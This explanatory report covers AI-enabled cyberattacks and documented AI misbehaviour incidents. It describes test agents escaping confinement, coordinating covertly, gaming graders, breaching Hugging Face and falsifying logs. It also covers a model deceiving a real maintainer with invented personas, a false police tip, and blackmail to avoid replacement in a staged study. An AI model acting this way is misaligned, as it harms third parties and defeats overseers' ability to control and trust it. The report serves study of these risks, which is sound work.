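| Gradual disempowerment | Many employers and officials, with no common plan | Dependence on AI grows faster, although the threat exists at any speed | Elections, tax systems and labour markets |

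## What changes when AI finds and exploits security flaws?

Chan and colleagues thought that defence might keep pace with attack in computer security, because both are largely software. Events since late 2025 support that view only for organisations that can fix their systems quickly. AI can now turn a newly published security fix into a working attack within hours, while many organisations still take weeks to install the fix.

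### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got into a handful of the about 30 organisations it targeted, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

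This was misuse, because people chose the targets and told Claude to attack them. The operators had built software that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, so that each job looked like routine technical work. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing it. With ten minutes of review for every four hours of machine work, one person could oversee 24 such jobs at once.

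Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure comes from activity on Anthropic's own service. It excludes anything the group did elsewhere, so the human share of the whole operation may have been larger. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools, but AI reduced the need for skilled labour, which had previously limited how many targets a group could work on at once.

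### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks to measure how far a model can carry an attack without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and takes 32 steps to compromise. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Claude Mythos Preview, the best-performing model as of April 2026, was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

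AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger protections and no planted route, so an attacker has to discover one.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

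Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that are supposed to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details.

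Because of the setup error, the results are much stronger evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. There were also no active defenders, so nobody can tell how often a security team would have caught the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the poor security the agency often sees.

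How the models worked matters as much as their success rate. In Zero Energy, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and devised new techniques. This makes a reassurance from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, out of date. He said earlier in 2026, while Anthropic was holding back Mythos, that such models were "not finding new attacks" but only exposing more vulnerabilities (Clarke, in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers amid delayed rollout*).

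Another test found a large but less dramatic improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can use the same skills. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Within a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number an earlier Claude model had found two versions before.

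Mozilla has staff who can check reports and write fixes, and Firefox updates itself automatically. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and inspect, have only a few unpaid maintainers, and some have none. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in such projects. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
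| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six, and maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found a lower share in Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* adds that Anthropic had put 4,613 findings into the ledger since Garrity's previous review in September. Many reports were therefore too recent for a fix, and the share fixed will probably rise. But the ledger recorded only 15 new fixes over the same period, so maintainers were fixing older flaws slowly too.

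The quality of the reports varies. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as real but of low severity. Maintainers have to read every false report, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

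The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this because it contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can use it to check whether the details Anthropic publishes later match what it recorded at the time.

Software companies and researchers elsewhere are finding more flaws too. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the recorded flaws, much the same share as before.

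Even at that steady share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. In August, however, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. The increase may have come in the second half of 2026, or the two figures may count different things. In either case, attackers are still ignoring nearly all of the flaws that AI has helped to find.

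### Why patching is now the slow step

A fix, or patch, protects only the computers that have installed it, and it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out where the flaw was. This used to take specialists days or weeks, which gave everyone else time to update.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn published security fixes into working attacks. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. It produced working attacks from eight of them, the first in under an hour. Users would have waited another 18 days for the Firefox version containing that fix. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks at an average cost of about $2,000.

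The Firefox tests ran the engine on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences. Real attackers would also have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Even so, the tests removed the need for expert labour, which had been the scarcest resource.

Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. If attackers without AI need 30 days to turn a fix into an attack, a company that takes 40 days to patch is vulnerable for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is vulnerable for 39 days. Even if it halved its patching time to 20 days, it would be vulnerable for 19 days, almost twice as long as before attackers had AI.

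A fix may also have to pass through several organisations before it reaches users. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the world's server hardware, fixed one serious flaw in mid-October 2026. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main companies that package Linux for users, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. That month OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the core of Linux and obtained 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million. Each would let someone who already had limited access to a machine take full control of it. If each flaw takes even a few days to check, fix and distribute, a single scan of this size creates years of work.

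The flaw that the Linux developers fixed in mid-October was especially urgent because an attacker could trigger it remotely without logging in. Anthropic, which had reported it, said that Claude had written a working attack. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers and saw scans that seemed intended to find them. About three weeks after the first fix, Hackaday still reported no bulk exploitation, possibly only because the flaw is harder to use than its severity rating suggests.

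### Who falls behind

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the debate about AI and security pays too much attention to well-equipped companies. They worry more about "trailing-edge" organisations, which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches slowly. Neglecting security can be rational for such an organisation if attacking it is not worth an attacker's time.

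Cheaper attacks make smaller organisations worth attacking. Suppose that breaking into a small parts supplier takes $20,000 of skilled labour and would bring in a $5,000 ransom, so nobody bothers. If an AI system can do the work for $500, the supplier becomes a profitable target even though its network hasn't changed. Murphy and Stone add that such organisations can't make themselves safe by copying today's best defenders, because attacks will arrive sooner after each flaw becomes public.

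Equipment that cannot accept updates is the hardest to protect. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* points to the energy sector, which still uses systems never designed to be connected to the internet. Faster patching won't help such systems, so the NCSC advises taking them offline or replacing them.

Patching also does not stop every kind of attack. According to the NCSC's annual report, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, deceptive messages (phishing), misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote access services. A company that has patched all its software can still lose its data if an employee gives a password to an impostor.

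### A discovery that no patch can fix

A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is harder to deal with than a bug, because fixing it may mean replacing the encryption method in every device that uses it, which can take years. Responsible disclosure normally means telling the maintainers privately and publishing later. Anthropic follows the industry convention of waiting 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, but neither timetable suits a mathematical discovery.

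AI models have begun to discover new attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that Claude found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Claude also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. The simplified version scrambles data fewer times than full AES, so this attack does not by itself break the encryption people use.

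Suppose a model found a weakness in a widely used encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and its developer published the result at once, without expert review. If the weakness were minor, organisations might wrongly conclude that the method was broken and keep using older encryption that is more vulnerable to quantum computers. If it were serious, criminals and intelligence agencies would learn of it at the same time as the people who had to respond.

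The developer could reduce both dangers by first showing the work privately to independent cryptographers and standards agencies, then publishing it with their judgement of how serious it is. But the usual disclosure timetables don't require this, and a government that wanted to read other people's messages might prefer to keep such an attack secret.

### Buying time for defenders

Developers can restrict their most dangerous models to people with a good reason to use them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and its Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals use other models with some safeguards removed. OpenAI has a similar scheme. Checking identities makes it harder to pose as a security firm, as the 2025 attackers did. However, it would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

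Restricted access also favours organisations that are already strong. A bank may get early access, but the small supplier with the worst security probably won't. Anthropic has reduced this problem for open-source projects by offering maintainers a scanner they can run when they choose, but the maintainers still have to sort through its findings and write the fixes.

Restrictions become much less effective once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has similar skills. Its developer can no longer withdraw it or see how people use it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners had access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay helps these partners fix urgent problems,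 but two weeks is less than half the time Hellekson thinks a large company needs for one critical patch.

Safeguards inside a downloadable model offer little extra protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the offensive security tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

Restricted access can therefore work only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. The NCSC's Haigh uses an AISI estimate of four to six months and expects open models to match the Astra models during 2027. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported similar work by its restricted Mythos model less than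 five months earlier.

Six months is long enough to install almost any patch, provided that somebody has written it. Shared patching tries to supply the people to do that work. Red Hat and its parent company, IBM, have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which checks reports of flaws in open-source software and adapts fixes to the older versions that companies still run. It had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. This approach addresses the shortage of fixes better than finding more flaws does. But 400 is small next to Anthropic's list of candidate flaws, and Lightwell reserves its most tailored help for selected business customers.

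### Does attack or defence gain more?

Defenders have an advantage that grows with time, because fixing a flaw takes it away from every attacker and each version of a program contains a limited number of flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively", after years of only being able to make attacks too expensive for most people. Xiao and colleagues suggest also creating fewer flaws, for example by rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

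This argument works best for software with a capable owner and automatic updates. It also assumes that developers remove flaws faster than they add them, which nobody has yet shown for software in general. The UK government has had some success outside the technology industry, with two pilot schemes that used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in its systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

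For most other organisations, attackers will probably gain more than defenders until at least the end of 2027. By then, models as capable as the ones that solved Zero Energy will probably be free to download. Many companies will still take weeks to patch their systems, and some factories and power stations will still have equipment they cannot update. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. Engadget reports that one such attack has already disabled some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days.

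Defenders could gain the advantage over attackers after 2027 if AI becomes as good at writing, testing and installing fixes as it is at finding flaws. The main uncertainty is how well attackers would do against defenders who also use AI to monitor their networks, which the Zero Energy test did not measure. If such monitoring works well, the period of greatest danger could be shorter, even for organisations that patch slowly.

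## When do AI systems break rules or cause harm on their own?

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and Claude did most of the work. In July 2026, AI agents in two tests attacked real organisations and people that nobody had told them to attack. Two older theories of why a system might do this make different predictions.

### Gaming the score

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can learn to raise it in ways they did not intend. This is *reward gaming*, which researchers usually call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to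 collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose that 20 out of 100 training tasks have no honest solution. An honest agent that solves all the others scores 80. A second agent solves the same 80, finds ways around the grader on half of the impossible tasks, and scores 90. If the grader checks only results, training favours the second agent, because admitting that a task is impossible scores no points.

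If this theory is right, systems will break rules to improve their scores, mostly where tasks are very hard and grading is weak. The theory gives no reason to expect a system to care about anything that happens after grading.

### Reasons to stay switched on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Nick Bostrom called this tendency *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

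Suppose a system's only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked for the next year. It estimates a 90 per cent chance of success if it stays in service and a 50 per cent chance if its owners replace it with a cheaper system. If resisting replacement would barely lower its chance of success, resisting is the better plan, even though the system places no value on its own existence. The argument fails if the system gives enough weight to its owners' wishes. It also fails if the job ends tonight, because staying in service after that would not help the system meet its goal.

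This theory predicts that systems with unrelated tasks will gather resources and avoid shutdown, even when the task is easy and nobody is scoring them. It also predicts that this behaviour will become more common as systems take on longer tasks and plan further ahead.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a program by exploiting one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

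Many of the tasks had no honest solution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be beaten through the specified weakness. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

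The agents exploited flaws in software they shared to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. About 1,200 of them used the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained each flag. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check this, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

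The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. OpenAI's first account described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test (OpenAI, 2026), but Wijk and colleagues found that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and were looking for data stored at Hugging Face that might reveal it. On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet. The next day hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. Around 95 per cent of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

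The agents divided the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments and had other agents recruit volunteers for risky experiments. The agents agreed on rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans and in many cases followed those rules, though they sometimes interfered with one another's work.

### Who noticed, and what was the damage?

Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been using unauthorised message boards since May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity late that month, but the people who later handled a related outage did not know how significant the activity was. They rebuilt the affected software in early July, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

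Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then most of the agents leading the attack had stopped, probably because an unrelated process had ended their runs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous attacker, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day.

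OpenAI says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. The day before it admitted responsibility for the breach, the company described another case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

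The known harm was limited. The agents read some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and took several of its credentials, and some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets its users download. It still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in outside investigators.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

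Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' *chain of thought*, the working text that a model writes before it acts. They used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as seeking credentials or shared infrastructure more generally, and 21 as trying to help the other agents.

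The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulative, but most carried on. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with records of their own conduct, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of them. The agents reasoned about the tampering as a way to fool the grader, although it looked like an attempt to hide from OpenAI's staff. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people.

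These findings are weaker because there was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding too readily with the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The incident closely fits the theory of reward gaming. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that helped produce the research model. It also found that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

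The agents' behaviour only partly fits the theory of instrumental convergence. Many agents collected access and credentials without a definite use for them, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts self-preservation, but the agents did not protect themselves. Several agreed to wreck or end their own runs so that others could learn something, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". This does not refute the theory, because an agent whose work ends when it submits an answer has little reason to survive.

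### A real maintainer in a simulated test

Less than two weeks later, the UK's AISI had a similar problem while testing seven models on simulated company networks. The models had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

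In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to retrieve the protected data and turned to a real open-source project, which it wrongly believed was connected to the simulated network. It submitted malicious code, then invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

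The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task honestly.

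### Did the model think its victims were real?

Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it believed this, the attack resulted from a factual mistake, and clearer information should have prevented it.

AISI tested this by replaying the situation. Researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether an attack would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

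The model's bad arguments also all supported the conclusion that its targets were simulated rather than real. If the model had simply been confused, it should have made some errors in the other direction too. AISI therefore describes this as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on.

In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). Unlike AISI, Anthropic found a warning that reduced attacks. *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 83 to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to say that its actions could harm real people.

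The two sets of replays may have started from different points in the task, which could explain the different results. Timing made a large difference in Anthropic's experiments. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model treated the plan as already justified in its own progress notes. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore be much more effective than one in the middle.

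### Claude and the police website

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude used its form to report that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

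Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Claude's message asked the police to get in touch, but that Claude left the name and contact fields blank. Claude seems more likely to have filled in the form because it was there than to have planned to mislead detectives.

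The site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", a complaint relevant to what companies should have to report. In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

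Claude had also broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic (2026) counts four such incidents. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, so a break-in from January was discovered only in August. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Few other developers could search on that scale, so the list of known incidents probably depends as much on which developers have searched as on whose models misbehave.

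### Blackmail in an invented company

None of these systems was clearly trying to save itself. The main evidence for such behaviour comes from staged experiments. In a May 2025 test, Anthropic cast Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) describes how the model could read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it and that the developer responsible was having an affair. The model sometimes threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced.

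Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, published the following month, extended the experiment to 16 models from several developers. Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases, a figure Gulf News repeated in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Models from other companies also used blackmail, which suggests that the cause was not specific to Anthropic's training.

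Critics object that the scenario nearly determined the outcome, because the researchers had put the compromising emails in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* notes that people usually explain such behaviour by subtle conflicts in a model's instructions, and that, as far as O'Reilly knew, nobody had seen it outside research. Agents have since deceived real people in the incidents of 2026, but none of those incidents involved blackmail to avoid replacement.

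Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the 2025 study, Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5 per cent where it wrote that the situation was a test. This difference counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction. It also makes later improvements harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, never used blackmail, but it often wrote that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic said in its report on that model, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it does not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

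Opus 4 behaved better when it wrote that it was in a test, but Mythos 5 attacked while writing that its victims were simulated. Perhaps models try to pass whichever test they suspect they are in, whether it measures ethics or hacking. If so, good behaviour in one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the other.

Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. If so, the model was imitating a familiar character, and its behaviour can be explained without reward gaming or instrumental convergence. The company says newer models no longer behave this way, partly because of changes in training.

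### Opportunistic or malicious?

The systems' apparent aims suggest the following classification:

| Case | Apparent aim | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Passing the test, and for some agents helping others to pass | Mostly opportunistic |
| Falsified transcripts | Fooling the grader | Opportunistic |
| Attack on the open-source project | Retrieving the data that AISI had asked for | Opportunistic |
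| Claude's break-ins during security tests | Completing the tests | Opportunistic |
| Forms sent to a government website | Finishing the task | Opportunistic |
| False police tip | Carrying out an invented example task | Opportunistic at most, since no instruction forbade sending forms |
| Blackmail of a fictional employee | Staying in service | Malicious, but staged |

On this evidence, malicious behaviour has appeared only in experiments. That is mildly reassuring, but an action's aim does not determine how much harm it does. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 pursued no goals of its own, but still calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The harm to the maintainer would have been the same if the model had invented colleagues to further a secret plan rather than to raise a test score.

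The distinction between the two types is also unclear. Some agents at OpenAI gave up their own tasks to help one another, a goal nobody had assigned them. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, even a system that blackmails someone to stay in service may be doing so to finish its assigned work. Its conduct would then look exactly like the malicious type even though its aim was opportunistic.

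Opportunistic behaviour may also turn malicious. In a November 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Researchers had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it gives developers a reason to take even harmless-looking cheating seriously.

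The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents that stop and ask should reduce opportunistic behaviour, but would do much less about a system that had acquired a goal of its own.

### Bad tests or a loss of control?

The more comforting explanation is that the people who set up the tests were at fault. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks without its usual safeguards, AISI left internet access open, and Anthropic's instructions did not mention forms. The Next Web argues that a model in one of the Claude incidents behaved "exactly as instructed, on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

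Poor set-ups explain much about when the incidents happened, but less about what the agents did. ExploitGym's instructions clearly specified which weakness to use, and many agents acknowledged that they were going beyond them. Agents given an impossible task have a reason to give up or ask for help, but that does not explain why hundreds of them chose to attack another company.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss of control possible. In a limited sense, the company had already lost control, because for days its agents pursued a project that no person had approved and that the company did not know about. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a much stronger warning in November 2026. Forbes Australia quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models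 for scoring well instead of for actually helping, and that they are learning to game the grading.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for the process Christiano describes, but weak evidence for his three-year date. The agents gamed a grader, pooled their abilities and ignored limits they understood. They made no sustained effort to hide from people or to keep running after the test, both of which a takeover would probably require. However, their tasks lasted only days, and an agent with a months-long assignment would have more reason to do both.

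## Can AI systems be made to follow rules, and who is liable when they do not?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack went beyond their task, and then carried on. They understood the rule, so the harder problem is getting a system to follow it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts proposals for preventing artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) from causing a catastrophe into three groups. Societal measures range from doing nothing to regulating or banning research. External constraints limit what a system can do, for instance by confining it to a computer without an internet connection. Internal constraints are part of the system's design, so they should work even without external ones.

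OpenAI relied on confinement in July 2026, but its agents escaped through flaws in software they shared. Confinement is still worth having, but that failure strengthens the case for internal constraints.

### From Asimov's laws to written constitutions

The best-known internal constraints are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In the 1942 story "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The manufacturer has strengthened the third law in this expensive robot. Although the laws are clearly ranked, the second and third balance at a certain distance from the pool, and the robot runs in circles around it, which nobody wanted.

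Philosophers later took up the problem under the name machine ethics. In the 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished a top-down approach, in which programmers encode an ethical theory or a list of rules, from a bottom-up approach, in which a machine learns from examples and experience. General rules conflict or fail to settle particular cases, while a machine that learns from examples may learn something its teachers did not intend. Wallach and Allen expected builders would have to combine the two approaches.

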